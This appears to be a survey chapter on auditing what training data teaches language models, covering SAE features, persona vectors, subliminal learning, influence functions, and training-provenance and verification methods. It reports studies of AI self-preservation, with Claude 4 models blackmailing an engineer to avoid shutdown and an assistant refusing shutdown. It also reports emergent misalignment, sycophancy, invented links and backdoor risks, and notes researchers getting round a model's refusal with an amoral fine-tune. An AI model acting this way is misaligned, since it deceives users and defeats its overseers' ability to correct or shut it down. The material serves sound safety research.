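A persona vector can only answer a question about one trait. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used SAE features to list what a dataset might teach without choosing a trait first. They studied the preference data in Dolci, the public post-training dataset for Olmo 3. Their main method has five steps:

1. Run an SAE over both answers in every pair and record which features are active.
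2. Group features that tend to be active together, because single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour.
3. Group pairs of answers that have similar features, ignoring which answer was preferred.
4. For each group of pairs, check whether a group of features is more common in the preferred answers than it is in the rest of the dataset.
5. Have a language model describe the strongest results from examples.

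The comparison in step 4 matters because preferred answers may be longer, which would make many features look preferred everywhere.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured how the features in its answers changed. The predictions accounted for most of the variation in these changes, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. A second method, for finding behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, did less well, with an R² of 0.58. Many of its groups contained only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

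The first method showed that some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model was less safe on standard tests than before preference training. The second method uncovered stranger habits, including flattering users who had speculative ideas about physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and adding links, nearly all of them made up, to answers on sensitive topics.

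An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test used prompts from Dolci itself. It therefore shows only that the model learned what distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones on familiar prompts. The method might not have predicted that training on insecure code would make a model malicious in conversation.

### Changing what the model learns

Once a developer knows what a dataset teaches, removing the responsible examples is the obvious remedy. Bhalla and colleagues also tried adding a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model has less reason to adopt it when nobody asks. A third approach steers the model's activations during training for the same purpose. The fourth, reward shaping, changes the score that training tries to increase:

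new reward = reward − λ × (strength of the unwanted concept)

Suppose a preferred answer has a reward of 2.0 and a rejected one has 1.5, but the preferred answer scores higher because it is heavily formatted. If the formatting strengths are 0.8 and 0.2 and λ is 1, subtracting them gives new rewards of 1.2 and 1.3, so training no longer favours the heavily formatted answer.

In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. The rarer habits were harder to remove. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links.

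Filtering out the questionable fan fiction did not fully work either. The earlier supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar examples, so the model already had the tendency, and related examples in the preference data may have strengthened it.

Formatting habits were hard to separate. Training against bold text, for example, often reduced tables and emojis too. Using individual SAE features limited these side effects but removed less of the targeted habit.

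After Bhalla and colleagues steered a model with a refusal vector during training, steering with the same vector had less effect on the trained model. A vector that worked before training may therefore be a poor measure afterwards, particularly if the developer used it in training.

### Traits that have no usable vector

A developer must name a trait and get the model to display it before scoring data with a persona vector. Zeng and colleagues tested how often this works in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They classed a trait as "natural" if the model already showed it strongly, "steerable" if the vector could bring it out, and "intractable" if the method gave no useful result.

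For Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. For gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. The remaining trait was "evil", for which gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples, so there were none to average.

The researchers got around the refusal by using a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. They extracted an evil vector from that version and added it to the original model, which raised the original's evil score to 62 out of 100 at the best setting. So a model may have a direction for a trait even when it refuses to demonstrate it. An auditor could not use this method without a related model that refuses less.

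All nine traits related to working as an agent, including "ethical" and "collaborative", were natural in both models, and steering barely raised them. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer in the opposite direction, so their study does not show whether these vectors could detect data that would make a model less ethical. They used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, including for its own answers. A full test took roughly 3 to 13 GPU-hours per trait, so testing many traits would take a lot of compute.

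### Scores depend on the model

A dataset's score applies to the model that produced the activations, and another model may react differently to the same data. Zeng and colleagues could steer 16 of 19 general personality traits in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. Blank and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning fails between different models because the models represent the same concept in different ways.

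A measurement can predict a model's changes fairly well but contain little information about the dataset. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a measurement, taken before training, that correlated at about 0.8 with how fine-tuning on insecure code later shifted the model on different prompts. But the measurement for one dataset predicted the effect of another nearly as well. It mostly captured how easily any training could shift the model's answer to each prompt.

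### Small effects and noise

A dataset can change a model even if no single example has a noticeable effect. Suppose each example pushes the model 0.01 towards a trait and also moves it about 0.1 in a random direction. For one example, the push is a tenth the size of the random movement. Over 10,000 examples, the pushes add up to 100, while the random movements mostly cancel and leave about 10.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found a similar pattern in number lists from biased teachers. They scored each list by how much more probability the untrained student assigned to it under the teacher's biased system prompt than under neutral prompts. The correlation between this score and the effect of one training step on the list was only 0.05 to 0.27.

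They then sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and its student's total drift towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. This supports scoring whole datasets, though ten averages will usually correlate more strongly than a thousand noisy examples. The scores predicted behaviour less well in Llama than in Qwen.

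Liu and colleagues used the same idea to limit the drift during training. They penalized movement towards the trait, which cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss on the main task. But they had to know which trait to look for before they could measure the drift.

Some drift also happens without any bias in the data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the model's probabilities for different animals shifted even when the teacher had no favourite. They fluctuated most for animals the model already favoured. A developer therefore needs a comparison run on neutral data before treating a small change as a sign of a hidden trait.

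### Does any of this work on subliminal data?

There seems to be no published test of the exact projection difference on subliminal data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports a negative result from a similar test. They compared the untrained model's average activations on 512 number lists from a biased teacher with its average activations on 512 lists it had written without a bias. This is nearly the average projection difference, but they didn't match the lists prompt by prompt.

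The difference in activations had no visible relation to the teacher's favourite animal. In this experiment, the researchers had biased the teachers by steering them with an animal vector, so they knew which direction to look for.

Gradients did better than activations. They show how a model would have to change to predict the data more accurately, while activations show how it currently processes the data. For steered teachers, the average gradient pointed partly towards the animal vector, clearly in Gemma 2B and less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B. For teachers biased by a system prompt, neither activations nor gradients revealed anything. Hadley and Gultepe say they probably could not have identified the animals without already having the right vectors.

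*From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports more success with activations. Its method averages a dataset's activations, adds the average to the activations of a model not yet trained on that dataset, and checks whether the model's answers become biased. According to the paper's abstract, this can reveal biases before training. However, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out that the tester must know what kind of behaviour to look for. Hadley and Gultepe also tried steering with their activation difference, but it had no coherent effect on animal preferences.

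Other measurements can find hidden signals once someone has a suspicion. *A balloon effect* (2026) uses a direction specific to the trait to mark the tokens most likely to carry it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses the probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to a text. A Qwen model and an Olmo model could each detect signals in text written by the other, but the scores overstated the strength of the evidence.

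### Looking for a trait that nobody has named

Another approach is to learn the direction from the data. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers froze a model and trained a single vector to make a steered teacher's number lists more probable. The trained vector closely matched the teacher's hidden vector, and a language model could describe the bias from how the trained vector changed the model's answers. Hadley and Gultepe had similar success with steered teachers, but vectors trained on numbers from prompted teachers did not reliably change the model's preferences.

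Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, succeeded with prompted teachers by searching for the prompt instead. They show that, on average, the teacher's own system prompt makes its responses more probable than any other prompt does. Their method, SALVE, looks for a prompt that comes close:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would normally go.
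2. Adjust these vectors until the model finds the number lists as probable as possible.
3. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences.
4. Build up a prompt one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that make the lists most probable.

SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on Qwen2.5-7B. The best earlier method did so in 7 runs, and the other seven methods never did. For the cat data, the prompt SALVE recovered described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

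SALVE also worked on mixtures of biased and unrelated data whenever the mixture still changed the student, but it was less reliable when the teacher had been steered. It sometimes found the trait in data that had no effect on a student under the usual training. Finding a trait is therefore a reason to examine the data's source, but it doesn't prove that the data will change the model.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, also avoid naming the trait, but their method, STIFLE, requires some training first. They fine-tune copies of one model on several different tasks, using data from the same teacher, and look for weight changes that are nearly the same every time. Roughly, they divide each change's average across runs by its variance. If three training runs move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in one direction, the result is 1/0.0067,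 or about 150. Movements of 0, 6 and 3 have a larger average, but the result is only 3/6 = 0.5.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including summarising news and continuing lists of names. When they exaggerated the shared change, the teacher's favourite animal began appearing in the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the change suppressed the preference with little effect on the tasks.

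The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher had no hidden trait, so someone still has to steer the model and interpret the answers. It also assumes that the trait affects every dataset in much the same way. Egan and colleagues gave the teacher the same system prompt for all ten tasks, and they have not yet tested a trait that appears only after a trigger.

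## Can a behaviour be traced back to the training examples behind it?

Scoring a dataset before training can help a developer predict behaviours the model may learn. If the model still develops an unwanted behaviour, the developer has to find the training examples responsible. Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour.

The ideal test is to remove the suspected training example and train the model again. Suppose a developer suspects that one advertisement made an assistant recommend Fanta. The developer would retrain the model without it and count the recommendations. If there are fewer than before, the advertisement was part of the cause.

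Nobody can test every example by retraining the model without it. A dataset of a million examples would need a million training runs, and even that would not be enough, because the random starting weights and the order of the data also affect the result. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a careful version of the test for only 50 examples on GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of those examples, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

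### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the outcome of this test without any retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from statistics to modern machine learning. The method calculates how the trained weights would shift if one example counted very slightly less, then scales this up to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely:

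change in behaviour ≈ (1/n) × ∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples and z is the example to remove. The other parts are:

- ∇φ, the behaviour gradient, which shows how fast the behaviour increases as each weight rises. The behaviour has to be a number, such as the log-probability of the answer "Fanta".
- ∇L(z), the example gradient, which shows how fast the model's loss on the example increases as each weight rises.
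- H⁻¹, the inverse curvature. The curvature H shows how sharply the average loss bends upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. Where it is high, the other examples hold the weights firmly in place, so removing one example changes little.

Suppose an example has a gradient of 1 for each of two weights, and the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Multiplying by the inverse curvature gives 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second. An example therefore has the most influence on weights with low curvature, which the rest of the data constrains least.

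A simple example has one weight, θ, and the four training values 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on each value z is half the squared distance, ½(θ − z)², training sets θ to the mean, which is 4. Removing the 10 and retraining sets θ to 2, so the true change in θ is −2.

The behaviour in this estimate is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The curvature is also 1. The example's gradient is θ − z = 4 − 10 = −6, and dividing by n = 4 gives −1.5.

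The estimate has the right sign but is a quarter too small. Removing the 10 leaves three values, so the exact calculation divides by 3, but the influence function uses the curvature of the full dataset, which means dividing by 4.

This error is negligible when someone removes one example from a million, but it can matter for large groups. For example, removing both 3 and 10 moves the mean by −2.5, but their separate estimates add up to only −1.25.

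The formula has further errors when applied to neural networks, because it assumes that training ended at the one set of weights with the lowest possible loss. But developers stop training before that point, and many different sets of weights may do equally well.

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining models on images of handwritten digits. For a simple classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit. They also found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise a different 7, although a search for similar images would have counted it as helpful.

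### From digits to language models

The curvature is a table with one row and one column for each weight, so for a model with 9 billion weights it would have 81 billion billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from much smaller tables. This let them study Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights.

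In one test, researchers looked for the training passages behind an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top-ranked passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with it, and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its human crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

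The larger model's results suggest that the assistant was imitating characters who want to keep living. But the researchers searched only part of the pretraining data, and they calculated the influences on the pretrained model even though a fine-tuned assistant wrote the answer. They also checked EK-FAC against a mathematical approximation of retraining. This approximation describes small changes around the finished model, so it could miss larger reorganisations during training.

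### Do the estimates match retraining?

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested this more directly in *MAGIC*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the data, and compared the actual losses on test examples with the losses that attribution methods predicted. The predictions from their method, MAGIC, had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while the best earlier methods did no better than random guessing.

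MAGIC works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate exactly how the final behaviour responds to changes in each example's weight in the loss. To use it, the developer has to be able to reproduce the run, including the order of the data, and may have to change the training procedure so that small changes in the data have smooth effects. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), each calculation takes about as much compute as the training run. One calculation covers every possible removal of data, but only for one behaviour.

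MAGIC estimates how one particular model would have turned out without an example, with the seed and data order fixed, whereas most earlier methods estimate the average result of training new models without it. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse the two, and that data from late in training has more influence on a model. An auditor investigating a finished model needs the estimate for that model, while a developer cleaning data for the next one needs the average.

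An attribution method may not need to make exact predictions if it can pick out the right examples. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on practical tasks such as finding toxic training data and tracing facts. No method was best at every task, and simpler tools sometimes did as well or better. In the toxicity test, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. They did much worse when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour.

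### Causes spread over many examples

Sometimes a small set of training examples causes a behaviour, as with the malformed translation data that made a Claude model switch languages. But if a model learns the same thing from 1,000 documents, removing any one of them hardly changes the behaviour, so each gets a score near zero even though together they are the whole cause. Actually retraining the model without each document in turn would give the same result, so a better approximation of that retraining cannot fix the problem.

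Grosse and colleagues found this pattern in language models. In their model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer, so a large share came from the other 99%. Passages rarely scored above 0.1, which means that adding one more copy of the passage would make the answer about 11% more likely.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested the effect of repetition under controlled conditions. They taught a small Qwen model invented facts, such as that a function with a made-up name always returns a certain value. Because the facts were new, the researchers knew which documents had taught each one. They then checked how many of a fact's documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

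A gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero.

The researchers attributed much of this to how the methods score a document. Only a few of its tokens state the fact, so averaging over the whole document dilutes their effect on the score. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the correct token. If the model has learned a fact well enough to give the correct token a 99% probability, this factor reduces that token's gradient to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be.

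Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of documents found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. Removing the factor also helped in a retraining test on real facts. When they deleted the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy on the facts fell by 8%, compared with 40% when they used the corrected ranking.

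These corrections help when a few tokens in each document contain the evidence. They may help less with a trait such as rudeness, which can be spread across a whole text. The tests covered only one-token answers.

### Searching for matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for phrases from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that does this for the open OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten training documents that contain each one. Its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in an average of 4.5 seconds.

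The tool is useful for checking facts and finding copied phrases. In one case, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data. But the tool's makers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

The tool can also miss the true source after small changes in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program breaks the long matches into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

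A text search can't find a training example that shares no words with the behaviour it caused. One student model came to prefer owls after being trained on lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. A search for "owl" would find pretraining pages about birds, but the model had also been trained on those pages before it saw the lists, and it did not prefer owls then. When training on insecure code leads a model to give hostile answers in conversation, the code and the answers may also share no phrases.

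Gradient methods can link an answer to training examples that share no words with it, but they often rank examples with shared words higher. When Kowal and colleagues traced a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, an ordinary influence function pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

They then replaced the gradient of that one answer with the gradient of the model's activation along an "evil" direction, a method they call Concept Influence. The top results were now about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing the data this method ranked highest also reduced the trait more than removing the data ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Projection scores based on persona vectors take less compute and roughly approximate the same calculation.

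### Which bad advice makes a model malicious?

Emergent misalignment is a good test for attribution because the training data and the resulting behaviour are about different subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 test questions were misaligned.

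To measure misalignment, the researchers had the model answer each question ten times and had another model score the answers. They then weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. This removes the effect of anything the answers share, such as being in English.

They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model. They did this 12 times for each choice of examples, with different seeds and data orders. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

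| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The ranking evidently contains information that a harmfulness rating does not. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate by only five points, so the cause was spread across most of the dataset. To make this model safe by removing examples, the developer would have had to remove nearly all of them.

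The ranking was more useful for choosing training data. A model trained on only the most influential tenth was about 20 points more misaligned than one trained on a random tenth, and a model trained on the least influential tenth was about 20 points less misaligned.

The rankings differed between models. For the career and education advice, scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, while scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Olmo's own scores worked best for changing Olmo's behaviour.

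Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some training examples have more influence than others. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples for these qualities had a smaller effect than selecting them by influence. So a developer would know which examples to remove but not what to avoid when writing new ones.

### Tracing a preference through numbers

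Subliminal learning is harder still to trace, because the individual examples look meaningless. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) passed on animal preferences through number lists in three small open models. They ranked the lists by their estimated influence on naming the animal, then trained new student models on lists from parts of the ranking.

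EK-FAC worked well for tracing a Qwen model's preference for dogs. Training on the top-ranked 30% of the lists had the same effect as training on the whole dataset, and students trained only on low-ranked lists named dogs less often than the untrained model did. The ranking was much less useful for elephants in the same model. In an Olmo model, ranking whole lists hardly worked for any animal except dogs.

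Scoring single tokens was more reliable, which fits earlier evidence that a few rare tokens carry the signal. Training on only the top 10% of tokens produced the full preference for dogs. An auditor who also has teacher models with other favourite animals can usually improve the results further by comparing the teachers. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent reason why attribution worked for some animals and models but not others.

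Like persona vectors, attribution needs a named behaviour, so it can help an auditor explain a preference for dogs but not discover one.

### Changing the training data on purpose

A developer can also add or change a whole category of training data and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. This avoids relying on weak scores for individual examples, but it tests only the categories someone thinks of.

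Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used this approach at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models had sometimes taken harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training on difficult tasks.
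- The safety training had not covered such situations, so Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Researchers first tried a direct remedy, fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant did not take the harmful option. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

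They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect rules, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses the assistant discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored the harmful option. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so differences in the number of transcripts do not explain the reduction.

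Training worked just as well with examples that looked much less like the test: conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations gave a rate of about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the principles Anthropic has written for it, the rate was 19%.

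These experiments are strong evidence about how to reduce blackmail. They show that including ethical reasoning in the responses helps much more than good behaviour alone, although the extra instructions may have changed the responses in other ways too. They are much weaker evidence about what caused the blackmail, because good training data could suppress it wherever the tendency came from.

Kutasov and colleagues think the gap in safety training was largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, whereas the blackmail test gave it tools. Adding tool descriptions to some of these chats made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

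Three other results are relevant to the role of pretraining. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if it was falling back on other AI characters. Training a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the later fine-tuning was unchanged. A larger mix of such stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

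Each result has another possible explanation. The safety training may simply have become tied to the name Claude, wherever the bad behaviour came from. New stories could reduce a tendency even if old stories did not cause it. A direct test would be to remove stories about hostile AIs from the pretraining data and retrain the model, but these experiments only added data.

The evidence against the other two explanations is also incomplete. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model and found that its behaviour kept improving, which suggests this training did not encourage blackmail. But they used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about training on coding or other difficult work.

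Grosse and colleagues' finding about the Hal passage gives some independent support to the idea that fiction plays a part, because it comes from a different model and method. However, it concerns an assistant that objected to being shut down, which is very different from blackmail.

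## What do records of a model's origin add?

Attribution can start only after someone has noticed a behaviour, but a record of a model's origin can point to a risk before that. Nobody can tell by reading number lists whether they came from a teacher model prompted to love owls or from an unbiased one. A developer with a record of which model wrote each set, and under what system prompt, knows which set to worry about.

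The student's starting weights matter too, because hidden traits pass most reliably from teacher to student when both share a base model. An auditor who knows each student's teacher and starting weights can decide which students to test first.

### What a useful record holds

| Entry in the record | How an auditor can use it |
|---|---|
| Data sources and versions | Find every model trained on a dataset that turns out to be faulty |
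| Model that generated the data, with its version and system prompt | Test the teacher for traits the student may have picked up |
| Filters | Work out what kinds of content could have got through |
| Starting weights | Judge how easily hidden traits could pass, and compare the model before and after training |
| Order of training | Repeat part of the training, or test whether another model descends from this one |
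| Checkpoints | Find the stage at which a behaviour appeared |

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a similar list for signed training records and adds the training code, software versions, hardware and random seeds. Its list has no separate entry for the model that wrote a synthetic dataset, although that model's identity is the most important fact for subliminal learning.

A record can identify a huge file by its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. A developer who publishes a dataset's hash therefore can't quietly replace the dataset later.

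*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that records how a model was trained. The developer first records a hash of the list of training documents and a cryptographic fingerprint of the starting weights. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer adds the documents used and a fingerprint of the new weights. Anyone can later check whether the ledger has changed, but not whether the training happened as described, because the developer could have written a false ledger from the beginning.

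### Tracing the students of a faulty teacher

An invented case shows how an auditor would use a complete record. A company discovers that version 2 of its model Tutor gives subtly harmful financial advice. Months earlier, Tutor 2 wrote 200,000 solutions to maths problems, and the company used the correct ones to train other models. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Search the records for every dataset that Tutor 2 wrote. This turns up the maths solutions.
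2. List the models trained on them, which are Ada and Ben. Ada's answers later helped to train a third model, Cleo, so Cleo goes on the list even though it never saw the maths solutions.
3. Compare starting weights. Ada and Cleo started from the same base as Tutor 2, so the auditor tests them first. Ben started from another company's model and is less likely to be affected, but the auditor can't rule it out.
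4. Ask all three for financial advice, both with and without the system prompts used in training. The auditor also looks for related faults, because a student may pick up a similar trait instead of the teacher's own.
5. Compare Ada's checkpoints from just before and just after the maths training. If the harmful advice appears only in the second, something in that stage probably caused it.
6. Retrain Ada from the earlier checkpoint on solutions to the same problems by a sound teacher. If the fault stays away over several runs, Tutor 2's solutions were very likely the cause, and the company also has a repaired model.

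Without the record, the auditor would have no reason to connect a set of correct maths solutions with bad financial advice, and would probably never look at Cleo.

### Finding a teacher that the record leaves out

Developers sometimes have a reason to omit a teacher, since training on a competitor's outputs may break that competitor's terms of use. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, identify the teacher by comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint of the same model or a close relative. They collect text from each candidate teacher and compute:

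score = (earlier checkpoint's loss on the text) − (student's loss on the text)

A model's loss on a text is lower when it assigns the text a higher probability. Suppose the earlier checkpoint has a loss of 1.5 on teacher A's text and 1.0 on teacher B's, while the student has losses of 1.2 and 0.9. The student assigns B's text a higher probability than A's, but so did the earlier checkpoint. The score is the drop in loss from the checkpoint to the student, which is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so A is the more likely teacher.

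Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students they distilled themselves, with four candidate teachers for each. The method always ranked the right teacher first. When they used the student's loss alone, they identified the right teacher in 29% of tests with a Llama teacher and in none with a Qwen or GPT-OSS teacher. When they applied the method to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the best match was DeepSeek's R1. Such results are less certain for public models, because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. The controlled tests covered only students with one teacher, used in the last stage of training.

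This method requires the models' output probabilities and a suitable earlier checkpoint. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a method for auditors who have only text from the current student and the candidate teachers.

A teacher model's owner can also watermark it in advance, so that its text carries a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the detector flagged 79% to 81% of texts written by students of watermarked teachers, compared with about 1.4% for students of unmarked ones. This doesn't help if the teacher had no watermark when it wrote the student's training data.

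### Checking what a developer claims

An auditor could check a training record by repeating the whole run, but this would cost as much as the original. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper protocol:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every training example and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
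2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. The auditor receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed and checks that it gives the reported starting weights and data order.
5. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the auditor samples 1% of the examples and checks whether the model fits them unusually well just afterwards. Models briefly fit recent examples better than other text, so invented checkpoints fail this test.
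6. The auditor measures how far the weights moved in each stretch, then repeats the training for suspicious stretches and a few random ones.

The seed makes it hard to invent a false training history for a finished model. If the developer altered even one example in the reported dataset, the seed would change and put the data in a completely different order, which would not match the saved checkpoints.

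Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests require 1.3% of the original training compute, plus the compute for any repeated training. In their experiments with GPT-2, they secretly added data to one stretch of training. The test in step 5 didn't detect the added data, because an auditor can't sample examples that the developer has hidden. But the weights had moved unusually far in that stretch, and repeating the training exposed the addition.

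The protocol can't rule out a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training, so it could miss a planted backdoor. It could also miss small direct edits to the weights. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way. This is a serious gap because developers now rely on it for the later stages of training.

For subliminal learning, it also matters which model produced the training text, and even a perfect proof of which text went into a model doesn't establish that. The same list of numbers has the same hash whether it came from a teacher model that prefers owls or from one without that preference. To check the source, an auditor would need evidence from the teacher's side, such as signed logs of its outputs, or a test like the one Rawat and colleagues developed.

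### Newer proofs of training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moved most of the work from the auditor to the developer. A program that runs during training writes a signed record of every update, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. Each record depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove or replace one unnoticed. The program repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they give the recorded result.

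If repeating updates were the only check, it would catch a single false update 1% of the time. With 100 false updates, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and with 500 it would be over 99%. In tests, the method almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when there was enough of it to poison a model. Liu and Sharma found that the earlier protocol could not reliably detect additions.

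Their system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. The practical version also assumes that developers can't tamper with the recording program, but the program runs on their own machines, so a determined company might find a way to do it.

Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust, because they let someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The auditor never sees the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, generating the proof took 131 seconds for the operations it covered. But the proof checks a claim about the finished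 model, not its training history. Liang and colleagues say that proving the full training process would take too much computation to be practical for large language models.

### Does one model descend from another?

The record's entry for starting weights is easier to check. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the arbitrary order of a layer's hidden units, each of which computes one of the layer's intermediate numbers. Swapping two units together with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged, so two models with different random starts would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but leaves them in the same positions as in the starting model.

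The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the two are in the same position. If a layer had only four units, all the positions in two unrelated models would match by chance once in 24 cases. In a real layer with thousands of units, this would practically never happen.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models was derived from Meta's Llama 2 and had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

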